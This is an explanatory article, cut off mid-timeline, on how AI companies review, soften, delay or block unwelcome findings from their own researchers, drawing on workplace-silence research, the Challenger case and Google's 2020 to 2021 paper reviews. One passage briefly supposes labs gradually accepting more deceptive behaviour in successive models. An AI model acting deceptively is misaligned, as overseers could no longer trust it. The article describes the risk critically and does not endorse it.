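# How AI labs handle unwelcome findings from their own researchers

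## What can happen to a finding inside a company

AI companies, including Google, its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, employ researchers to study what their models can do, how the models fail and how they affect users. These researchers are often the first to learn that a product is flawed or harmful, because they have usage data, unreleased models and computing power that outsiders lack. Their employers decide which of these findings anyone writes down, circulates, publishes or acts on.

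An unwelcome finding is a result from a company's own staff that could lose the company money, harm its reputation, expose it to legal risk or delay its work if others learned of it or someone acted on it. Such findings are much older than AI. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung damage, in their own workers, and that Exxon had good evidence of climate change in the late 1970s. Neither industry disclosed what it knew. They also argue that technology companies may come upon such results more often than most companies because their products routinely record what users do. For example, a company that moderates posts learns how many harmful posts there are without setting out to study the question.

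Most unwelcome findings are far smaller than these, and companies often have good reasons for holding a paper back. A result can be dropped or changed at every step of the usual process from idea to publication, so judging any one case takes some knowledge of that process.

### The path of a result

Few companies publicly describe what happens to a finding internally. The fullest account comes from Twitter, in a supplement to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), the company's study of whether its ranking algorithm gave some political parties more reach than others.

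A finding begins with the choice of a question. In November 2019 the Twitter team wrote down hypotheses about abusive content, political polarisation and misinformation, without input from anyone outside the team. In June 2020 it put the political questions first because better outside data existed for them. The document with the original hypotheses stayed private, so readers have only the team's word that nothing else influenced the choice. Some companies review research at this stage. Google's "sensitive topics" review asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public-relations teams before they studied certain subjects, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020).

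Researchers then need staff, data and, in an AI lab, time on expensive chips to study the question. The Twitter team applied in December 2019 to the internal process that allocates staff, which was also when the project became widely known in the company. The work was judged valuable and got staff. But at Google DeepMind, teams working on Gemini, the company's commercial family of models, get more resources than teams doing research, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. A project that gets no staff or chips produces no findings, even if nobody objects to its subject.

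In the next stage, analysis and drafting, researchers choose what counts as a result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards in several studies of Meta's platforms. In one internal study of benefits to well-being, researchers accepted a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect less than one time in ten. A collaborative study of the 2020 US election found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump after people left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015. Correcting for the number of comparisons raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant. This correction is sound practice when a study tests many outcomes, but the critics object that researchers applied the looser standard to a benefit and the stricter one to a possible harm.

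Colleagues then comment on the draft or on early results. At Twitter this improved the work. The public policy team, which a sceptic would expect to soften results, pointed out that the first analysis covered only the United States and Britain, and the researchers extended it to seven countries. Several teams distrusted the single source of media-bias ratings, so the researchers licensed a second.

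Publication review is the internal approval that a paper needs before staff may submit or post it. Twitter required sign-off from several groups:

- the public policy team, on the paper's likely effect on policy
- investor relations, on rules about releasing information that could move the share price
- intellectual-property lawyers, on company secrets and on licences for other people's data
- the communications team, on terminology and on publicity, with no remit to suggest changes to the interpretation
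- two technical reviewers, usually employees and nominated by the authors, on rigour and presentation

Twitter's review of the paper began on 27 August 2020, and nobody asked for changes. After a separate privacy assessment, a journal editor had the manuscript by 25 September. Twitter could refuse a paper, but the authors knew of no case in which it had. This record is creditable, but the account comes from a paper that itself needed the company's approval, and the absence of known refusals covers only papers that researchers submitted for review.

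A company can publish a finding, change its product in response, or do both. Many published papers lead to no product change. A result can also change a model without being published, by feeding into a risk assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company assesses severe risks, lists model evaluations, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the inputs to its assessments.

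### Six fates

Six outcomes cover most of what happens to an unwelcome finding. They can overlap.

- *Acted on*: the company changes a model, a product or a plan because of the finding. In OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company describes how internal use of a model exposed behaviour that its tests had missed, after which it paused access, built new tests and restored limited access.
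- *Noted without action*: people who could respond learn of the finding, and the thing it concerns stays as it was. Leaked documents show Meta staff worrying as early as 2017 that children were lying about their ages to use virtual-reality products, and raising child-safety concerns ever since, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues report.
- *Reworded*: the paper comes out with the finding softened or gone. One paper toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked, a source said in Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).
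- *Delayed*: the company approves the paper but holds it for a time. DeepMind put a six-month embargo, a fixed wait before release, on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report of April 2025 that Slashdot quoted.
- *Blocked*: the company refuses release. DeepMind held back work that showed weaker performance by Google's own models, researchers told the Financial Times, as summarised in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.
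- *Never commissioned*: nobody does the study, because somebody foresees the trouble its answer would bring. Four Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality devices.

The Meta employees also alleged that the company deleted and edited evidence of harm. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Repeated warnings suggest that earlier ones had not settled the matter, but they don't prove that the company did nothing in between.

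Delaying a finding can amount to blocking it. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022), discussing papers that uncover wrongdoing, says that publishing late may have no more value than not publishing if the work's value to society depended on its timing. AI companies replace their models quickly, so a result delayed by six months may describe a system that few people still use.

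A company can also block a paper but still act on its finding, and whether that is good handling depends on who needed to know. For example, researchers might discover a way to make a model leak personal data, and the company might fix the fault without disclosing it. Users would be safer, but other labs whose models may have the same fault wouldn't learn about it.

### Two meanings of "absorb"

When people say that a company "absorbs" criticism from its own staff, they may mean that it learns from a finding and changes the product. They may also mean nearly the opposite, that it neutralises the finding by thanking the researcher, perhaps setting up a team, and carrying on as before.

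In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton describes how companies neutralise their safety teams. He writes that executives at Meta, Google and Twitter hired idealistic people to build safeguards and gave their work priority for a while, then lost enthusiasm and moved the money elsewhere. Some employees spoke out, and the company dissolved the team in a reorganisation. This is one reporter's generalisation, and he doesn't count the teams that lasted, but it explains why having a safety team is little evidence that a company will act on the team's findings.

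Publication can also neutralise a finding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies can publish selectively on the remedies that worked, which gives an impression of steady repair whether or not the problem is shrinking overall. To tell whether a company learned from a finding or neutralised it, one has to check whether the finding led to a change in the problem it identified, such as a model giving dangerous advice. A company can set up a new team, hold a meeting or have an executive reply warmly in either case.

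### Legitimate grounds for review

A lab that published everything its staff wrote, on the day they wrote it, would do harm. A draft can contain errors, give away trade secrets such as the details of a training method that was expensive to develop, expose users' private information, or describe a security flaw that attackers could exploit before anyone fixes it. It can also include technical detail that helps someone build a weapon or misuse a model. *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, from Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, lists malicious use and accidents among the risks that researchers should weigh before release.

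Work also stays inside for more mundane reasons. *On closed door AI safety research*, an essay based on conversations with current and former lab staff, attributes most unpublished safety research to the time that writing takes and to results too slight to be worth the effort. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the essay's author that staff are "generally very free to publish things" but that teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. The essay expresses confidence that labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about the reasons.

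A review process set up for good reasons will also stop papers for bad ones. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk, and that the overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, a description of how a safeguard works helps a competitor copy it and a critic find where it fails.

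A company can also widen its grounds for blocking publication from protecting secrets to denying competitors anything useful, which covers most good research. In 2025 Meta began to require additional review before its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) could publish, according to The Information, a technology news site. The company had been pushing the lab to contribute to products and to spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Some members of the lab saw the review as a new restriction on their freedom. Meta's reason was not about bad news, but a reviewer who can stop a paper for helping a competitor can stop an embarrassing one on the same ground, and the author may never learn the real reason.

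A contract can limit a company's review of a paper before publication. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reproduces a research contract that gives the company thirty days to read a paper before it is published. In that time the company may require the investigator to delete confidential information, and it may ask for up to thirty more days to file patents. It must still let the investigator disclose enough about the data to give a complete and accurate account of the results. The terms do not allow the company to object because it dislikes the conclusions. But the contract covers an investigator working with the company's data, and an employee who writes a paper as part of the job rarely has such terms.

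### Five gates

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a mild preference for good news can distort what a lab publishes.

Suppose a lab's researchers produce 100 findings, half of them favourable to the company and half unfavourable. Each finding must get through five steps: the researcher's decision to write it up, a manager's approval, publication review, legal review and a public-relations check. At each step, 95% of the remaining favourable findings and 80% of the remaining unfavourable ones get through.

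| After gate | Favourable findings left | Unfavourable findings left | Unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 47.5 | 40 | 46% |
| 2 | 45.1 | 32 | 41% |
| 3 | 42.9 | 25.6 | 37% |
| 4 | 40.7 | 20.5 | 33% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 16.4 | 30% |

About 39 favourable and 16 unfavourable findings are published, so unfavourable findings drop from half of what the lab found to about 30% of what it publishes. Yet no single review looks like censorship, because each reviewer approves four in five unfavourable papers. About 11 of the 45 or so unpublished findings are favourable, so a manager accused of burying bad news could truthfully point to good news that also went unpublished.

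Each gate multiplies the ratio of unfavourable to favourable findings by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Five gates multiply it by about 0.42. Adding a gate tilts the findings that get through further towards favourable ones, even if its staff are no more timid than those at the other gates.

In practice, mild unfavourable findings would pass every gate more easily than devastating ones. If reviewers stopped a fifth of the unfavourable findings at the first gate, they would tend to stop the harshest, and the rest would have a better chance at later gates. More than 16 might then survive, but they would be the milder ones, so a count of papers would understate what had been lost.

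A company's published research can favour welcome results without any instruction from management. Publication bias, in which favourable results are more likely to be published, is common in science. *Reproducibility* (2025) gives ordinary causes for it: journals reject negative results, writing them up takes time from other work, and few people cite them. The paper adds that AI researchers seldom publish negative results at all. A negative result, such as a method that failed to help, is not always unwelcome to a company. But when it concerns the company's own product or safeguard, it faces both these ordinary obstacles and the company's reluctance to publish unwelcome findings.

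An outsider sees only the 39 favourable and 16 unfavourable papers that the lab published. Suppose a second lab also has 100 findings, only 30 of them unfavourable, and publishes 55 without regard to what they show. On average, it will also publish about 39 favourable papers and 16 unfavourable ones. The first lab had more unfavourable findings and filtered them, but an outsider can't tell this from the published papers. They would need to know what each lab found, or how its gates treated the two kinds of paper.

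Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a paper in which Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell substantially after the platform banned several key accounts at once. The company had faced hate speech since its beginnings and had presumably tried other measures, but the critics knew of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed or backfired. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the bans were the first measure Facebook had tried or the first that had worked. The critics think the second is more likely, which is reasonable but unconfirmed.

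People leak documents because the documents are damaging, so a leak can establish that a company buried a particular result but gives little idea of how often it does so. Bak-Coleman and colleagues take the leaked studies as a sign of a much larger volume of suppressed work, and they may be right, but checking this would require knowing how many studies the companies began. Medical researchers try to supply that number in their own field by registering trials before they start.

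## Why employees keep bad news to themselves

In the five-gate example, the first gate was the researcher's own decision whether to write a finding up. If the researcher doesn't, there is no rejected draft or reviewer's comments, so outsiders rarely learn of the finding. Management scholars and psychologists have studied this kind of withholding for decades, mostly among office workers, nurses, engineers and university students.

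Organizational silence is the widespread withholding of concerns by employees who think that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, both of New York University, named it in *Organizational silence* (2000). They wanted to explain why most of a workforce would stay quiet about a problem that everyone could see. They built their theory from earlier research on feedback and group behaviour and didn't test it on new data.

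### How managers discourage bad news

The theory starts with two habits of mind among managers. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of Morrison and Milliken's paper, describes the first as a fear of negative feedback. People who receive criticism often ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack whoever gave it. Managers find criticism from subordinates less believable and more threatening than criticism from their own bosses.

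Managers' second habit is to assume, usually without saying so, that employees look after themselves rather than the organisation, that senior people know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. A manager who believes this sees little point in surveying staff or including them in decisions. When employees object to a plan, the manager assumes that they feel threatened by it or haven't understood it. Employees who feel shut out then become less committed and less trusting, which seems to confirm what the manager thought of them.

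Employees work out together how risky it is to speak up, usually from second-hand information, and they often overestimate the danger. Morrison and Milliken give the example of someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Colleagues may connect the two events and spread the story that the company punishes dissenters, whether or not it does. Staff at an AI lab could draw the same conclusion from a dismissal, such as those at OpenAI in 2026, whatever the employer's reasons. Silence alone is therefore poor evidence that a company has punished anyone for a finding, since employees may keep quiet even if it never has.

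Senior managers may not notice that employees are withholding bad news, because they can easily mistake silence for agreement. Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be worse where top managers have worked together for years, where many layers separate them from junior staff, and where they differ from those staff in age, sex or ethnicity.

Not everyone accepts that managers' fear is the main cause. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* points out that many managers lack the authority to change anything and answer for short-term results, so they have little to gain by asking for ideas. Confident managers also often fail to ask for feedback, which threatened egos would not explain. The two explanations call for different remedies, since training a research manager to welcome criticism will do little if that manager can't delay a product launch.

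### What employees expect to happen

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) is based on interviews of 25 to 45 minutes with 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. They worked in consulting, financial services, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average.

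Of the 40 employees, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Roughly a quarter said they could speak only to certain people or on certain subjects, and most of these could discuss a specific task or project but not a wider concern about the organisation. If lab researchers are similar, they would more readily report a fault in one test than question whether a product should exist.

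The interviewees gave these reasons for staying silent, and most gave more than one:

| What the employee feared or believed | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Others would see them as a troublemaker, complainer or tattletale | 30% |
| Speaking would damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| Speaking would make no difference | 25% |
| They would lose their job, a promotion or similar | 22.5% |
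| Speaking would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

About a third also cited their own inexperience or low rank, 30% a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation, and 20% a poor relationship with their supervisor.

Formal punishment comes fourth in the table. Milliken and colleagues suggest that employees fear a label such as "troublemaker" because coworkers then stop trusting them, leave them out of discussions and stop cooperating. Their work gets worse, and their career suffers for what looks like an ordinary reason. AI researchers could lose a great deal this way because they depend on colleagues for data, staff and time on expensive chips. A rule against retaliation might prevent a dismissal, but it would be hard to enforce against a colleague who takes longer to reply.

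Of the 34 people who had stayed quiet, 26 gave some reason to think that colleagues knew of the same issue and felt equally unable to raise it. Some had learned to keep quiet from a bad experience of their own, and others from seeing what happened to someone else.

The study is good evidence about how people reason but weak evidence about how common silence is. Its 40 interviewees were fairly young, came from one university, had volunteered for a study about speaking up at work, and were recalling past events. The 85% figure includes anyone who had ever held back one important concern, even if they had raised twenty others. Milliken and colleagues thought their interviewees were more likely to understate their silence than to exaggerate it, because MBA students like to think of themselves as people who speak up.

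Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later tried to isolate one of these causes, a lack of power. They ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. People who felt they had little power relative to others were more likely to withhold concerns. The effect was much smaller among those who thought their supervisor was open to input, according to IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?*. So whether a junior researcher speaks up may depend heavily on one manager, even in a company with a generally poor record.

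### Reluctance without a boss

People hesitate to deliver bad news even when nobody can punish them for it. Psychologists call this the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment in which Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser demonstrated it. Participants, who thought they were there to compare deodorants, overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home immediately. Some heard that the news for him was very good, others that it was very bad. They had no relationship with Lester to protect and no obvious reward or punishment to expect.

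Participants who heard that the news was good were more likely to pass on the whole message. Those who heard that it was bad tended to tell Lester to call home without saying what kind of news it was. Employees can soften a finding in the same way, by saying nothing false but leaving out the most important part.

A 1979 field experiment, reported in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Strangers were more likely to return cards with favourable messages than cards with unfavourable ones, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

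Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news, a tendency known as the MUM effect. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), one woman in each of 165 pairs had to give the other good or bad news, and the researchers timed how long she took to respond. The effect appeared with both friends and strangers, and the results best fitted a concern about how the messenger would look. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment with 309 people who had to share news face to face, by text message or by email. They were most reluctant when the news was bad, whichever channel they used, but the results better fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient.

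The reason employees withhold bad news affects which remedies could work. An anonymous reporting form protects a researcher who worries about looking bad, but it does less for one who doesn't want to tell a friend that the friend's last two years of work have failed.

These experiments involve brief messages between people with little at stake, a very different situation from that of a scientist deciding whether to circulate a damaging result. Workplace studies suggest that hierarchy makes people more reluctant to share bad news. Milliken and colleagues cite research in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors, particularly if they wanted promotion or distrusted their boss, but note that the evidence on this is inconsistent.

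### Teams that report their mistakes

In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson, now at Harvard Business School, compared medication errors across eight hospital units and expected the units with better leadership and teamwork to have fewer. Their recorded error rates were higher. An assistant who didn't know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed staff, and found large differences in how openly people discussed mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the better units were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more.

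Eight units are too few to settle the matter, but it raises a real problem for anyone who counts bad news. A lab that reports many faults in its models may have worse models, or staff who look harder and say what they find. Ranking labs by the number of faults they disclose could therefore reward labs whose staff keep quiet.

Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company measured psychological safety, the shared belief among members of a team that they can take interpersonal risks with one another, such as admitting an error or asking for help. Teams with more of it were more likely to seek feedback and discuss mistakes, and teams that did so performed better. The study measured safety, behavior and performance at about the same time, so it can't rule out that success made teams feel safe. It also concerned relations within a team. A close group of researchers might discuss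 an unwelcome finding freely among themselves and still not send it to the executives who could act on it.

James Detert and Edmondson looked in 2011 at why people stay silent even under managers who have given them no cause for fear. Across four studies, they identified five beliefs about speaking to people in authority:

- The boss feels ownership of the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
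- An employee needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem.
- Employees shouldn't go over their boss's head.
- Employees shouldn't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms a person's career.

People bring such beliefs with them from earlier jobs and other experiences of authority. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* reports from the study that people who stay silent often feel that speaking would be out of place, rather than feeling afraid. A new manager who is sincerely open to criticism may therefore hear none for some time.

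The belief that people need solid data before speaking up is probably especially strong among scientists, who are trained not to announce weak results, and early signs of harm are usually weak. A researcher who waits for a larger sample before telling anyone is following good scientific practice, but the product may be on sale by the time the sample is large enough.

### Warnings that managers heard

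Sometimes employees speak up and managers listen, but the warning still changes nothing. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals called O-rings in a joint of one of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records and published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996.

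Engineers had known about damage to the O-rings since 1981, and they had reported it. Vaughan traced what happened to those reports. The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When some appeared, engineers analysed it, found that the joint still had a margin of safety, and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again without disaster, which seemed to support the analysis. When worse damage appeared, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat as normal what it would once have treated as a warning.

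The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the unusually cold weather. Managers at NASA challenged their data, which didn't show a clear link between temperature and damage. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the objection. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules and didn't believe they were gambling with lives.

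Gradually accepting worse results is a different failure from organizational silence, and encouraging people to speak would not be enough to fix it. An AI lab could make this mistake by comparing each new model only with the last one. If testers accept a small amount of deceptive behaviour in one model, slightly more in the next may look like a minor change. Writing down a limit before testing begins would give testers a standard that doesn't depend on the previous model, although the lab could still revise it.

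Vaughan studied one case, and she knew how it ended when she reconstructed it. Engineers in many fields accept small anomalies and turn out to be right, but sociologists rarely study those decisions. The study shows in detail how a warning can lose its force but not how often this happens.

In 2001, Mark Keil and Daniel Robey described a "deaf effect" in troubled software projects, in which a manager receives a report that a project is in trouble and carries on regardless. In later experiments, participants played managers who had to decide whether to continue a project after such a report. The results suggest that the decision depends on who delivers the report as well as what it contains.

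Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson found in 2006 that people took a warning more seriously when it came from someone credible. Arno Nuijten, Keil and Harry Commandeur found in 2016 that people were less likely to ignore an auditor they saw as a partner than one they saw as an opponent. Participants in both studies made decisions about imaginary projects, with no real money or careers at stake. If the findings carry over to labs, a safety team would have to choose when to object, since objecting repeatedly could lose it the standing it needs to be heard.

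### When speaking up pays

Employees who expect to suffer for speaking up are sometimes wrong. In experiments published in 2008, Steven Whiting, Philip Podsakoff and Jason Pierce found that raters gave better performance scores to employees who made constructive suggestions. Mona Weiss and Morrison reported in 2019 that people who spoke up gained status.

However, the content of the message matters. Ethan Burris found in 2012 that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than employees who spoke in support of them. An unwelcome finding is nearly always a challenge, so his result is probably the better guide to what a lab researcher can expect.

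Most of the workplace research relies on people's reports of their own silence, and surveys often measure the silence and its supposed cause in the same questionnaire. Someone who is unhappy at work may give gloomy answers about both, which can make the two seem more closely linked than they are. Field experiments are scarce, partly because few companies would let researchers vary how managers respond to bad news.

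### Evidence from AI companies

No published survey of staff at the leading AI labs appears to have a clear sample and method. Applying the research above to those labs is therefore an inference, though some weaker evidence supports it.

Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. These figures deserve little weight without a sample size and an account of how the agency found its respondents, and "AI workers" is a much wider group than lab researchers.

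The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations. The engineers could easily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, and many knew what safeguards they wanted, but they lacked the authority to introduce them and worked under deadlines and reward systems that favoured speed. This looks more like powerlessness than fear, although the lead researcher also said that raising concerns was bad for engineers' careers.

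*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* quotes current and former insiders at leading labs who didn't know or trust their employers' reporting systems. One expected that using the official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Milliken's interviewees had similar fears. These few quotations can't show how many of the insiders' colleagues would agree.

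The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections, has designed a survey about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, and AIWI plans to publish a report. Participation is voluntary, so people with a grievance may be over-represented and the most frightened may not respond.

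Some lab staff do speak up. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. In most of the whistleblowing cases AIWI has collected, people raised their concerns internally first and usually went outside only after that failed. These cases leave out people whose managers fixed the problem and people who never mentioned it.

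Lab researchers also differ from the employees in the older studies in ways that could make them more or less willing to speak up. Many have skills that other employers want, which should make speaking up less risky. But if much of their wealth is in company shares and those other employers are a handful of similar labs, they may feel they have more to lose than a consultant or a nurse.

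## Google's review of sensitive topics and the language-model paper, 2020–2021

In 2020 several researchers at Google wrote papers that reflected badly on the company's technology and submitted them for internal review. Reporters obtained drafts, emails and a recording of a staff meeting, so outsiders can follow what happened next more closely than usual.

Current and former employees told Reuters that Google's ordinary publication review looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Some subjects made managers nervous long before Google had a rule about them. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that Google's first paper on fairness in machine learning, published in 2016, was held up for months while the company debated whether to publicly discuss discrimination by software. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google that year to work on such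 problems, then went through rounds of meetings with lawyers over a paper on software that detects smiles. She had chosen smiles partly because people associate them with good things.

### The sensitive-topics review

Three employees dated the start of the sensitive-topics review to June 2020. This second check, by legal, policy and public-relations staff, began before the research did and applied to several dozen listed subjects, including:

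- bias in Google's own services
- systems that recommend or personalise web content
- analysis of faces and of sentiment, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation
- location data, self-driving vehicles, home security, insurance, telecoms and the oil industry
- China, Iran, Israel, religion and COVID-19

An internal page gave the reason: more and more often, "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

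The rule is easy to accept for some of these subjects. A careless sentence about China or Israel could cause trouble for a company that operates worldwide, and the scientist who wrote it might not see the problem. The rule is harder to accept for research on bias in Google's services, because it required researchers who were looking for faults in the company's products to talk to public-relations staff before starting.

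An early conversation can keep a researcher from spending a year on a paper that lawyers will never release. It also leaves less evidence, because a researcher who drops an idea after a discouraging meeting has no draft to compare with a published paper. Reuters found edited papers but gave no count of abandoned projects, so the review may have had most of its effect on projects that researchers dropped before writing a draft, or it may have had hardly any effect.

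Jeff Dean, who ran Google's research division, said its staff had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. But four researchers, including Mitchell, told Reuters they thought Google was starting to interfere with important studies of harm. Both could be right, since a company can publish many papers on ethics and still soften those about its own products.

### Three edited papers

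Reuters described three papers whose authors changed them at Google's request. It is unclear how far the new review was responsible for these changes, because managers also intervened at later stages.

The first paper was about recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts or products to show each user. Shortly before publication in the summer of 2020, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added that they shouldn't hide from "the real challenges". One of the researchers later told reviewers that the authors had removed every reference to Google products. Reuters compared a draft with the published paper:

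| Draft | Published version |
|---|---|
| "concerns" that the technology can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" | the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness" |
| "insufficient diversity of content" | "diversity of content" |
| the technology can lead to "political polarization" | not in the passage that Reuters quoted |
| a mention of YouTube, which Google owns | no references to Google products |

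The edit turned a list of harms into a list of benefits. A later version of the paper, *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), is slightly less positive than the table suggests, although its text may differ from the one Reuters read. It lists accurate information, fairness and diversity as goals that earlier researchers had proposed for recommender systems, along with reducing addiction and polarisation. Readers could infer that the systems may cause addiction and polarisation, but the passage doesn't state this.

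Elsewhere they are quite critical, calling the industry's current practice "fundamentally reactive" and writing that the recommenders with the most troubling side effects often rely on endless scrolling or autoplay. Their case studies name Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Yahoo, but not YouTube, which is among the best-known services with autoplay. So the general criticism remained, but readers no longer saw its connection to Google.

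The 2020 version also omitted credit to Google researchers, and Reuters couldn't find out why. The 2021 version names two more authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon. A footnote says that earlier versions had left their names out "by determination of their employer", but gives no reason for the decision.

The evidence about the second paper, the one with the softened reference to Google Translate's mistakes, is thinner because it comes from a single source. In the published paper, the authors say that they used Google Translate and, separately, that part of their method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations". They don't explicitly say that the inaccurate translations came from Google Translate.

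The third paper, "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", reported a new result about large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing, most of it from the internet. It showed that such a model can repeat parts of that writing, including people's personal data and a page from a Harry Potter novel. One employee called the review a "long-haul", with more than 100 email exchanges between authors and reviewers. A draft had described how these disclosures could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The authors removed the discussion of these legal risks, and Google published the paper in December 2020.

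Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, described the edits in an email to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021. The Reuters reporters Dastin and Dave (2021), in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, list what he said the lawyers had required:

- "concerns" became "considerations", and "dangers" became "risks"
- references to Google technology came out
- the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content came out
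- the words "breach" and "sensitive" came out

Carlini called the edits "deeply insidious". Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no objection to the subject, but had edited the paper thoroughly because the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately.

Google's explanation is reasonable for part of the list. "Breach" has a legal meaning, computer scientists aren't experts in European privacy law, and a plaintiff could quote a Google paper against Google. The explanation doesn't cover "concerns", which is an ordinary word for what the authors thought about their result. It also doesn't cover the leaked copyrighted text, since the authors could have reported that a model reproduced a page of a novel without saying whether this was lawful. The list comes from Carlini, but Google reportedly disputed the motive attributed to the lawyers, not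 the edits.

The paper still included its main finding, so other developers could learn from it that their models might leak training data, but not how serious the researchers thought this was.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Timnit Gebru joined Google in 2018 and led its Ethical AI team with Mitchell. Earlier that year, while at Microsoft, she had helped show that commercial face-analysis software, including Microsoft's own, made far more mistakes on Black women than on white men. According to Simonite, a Microsoft product manager asked her some questions about the study and nothing further happened. Microsoft kept its research division fairly separate from the business.

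Her team's criticisms had sometimes changed Google's products. Gmail's suggested replies tended to use male pronouns for engineers, and after a member of the team raised the problem, Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers.

The paper that ended her time there was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" The title compares language models to parrots, which repeat words without understanding them. The paper was a survey of existing research with 128 references and no new experiments. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the four risks that the authors set out in a draft:

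- Training large models uses a lot of electricity. Rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change does most harm to poor and marginalised communities.
- The training text is too large for anyone to check. It contains abusive language, and it under-represents people who write little online.
- Money and effort spent on ever larger models don't go to other approaches, such as smaller models trained on carefully chosen text.
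- Fluent text can mislead people. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested him.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mentioned BERT, Google's language model, more than a dozen times. BERT helped run Google's search engine, which had brought in $26.3 billion in the latest quarter, according to Vice. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising.

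The dispute then went as follows, mostly in Simonite's account.

- *September 2020*: Forty Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, and nobody from the Ethical AI team received an invitation. That month Gebru and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed to write the paper. Mitchell and three other Google researchers joined them, along with one of Bender's students.
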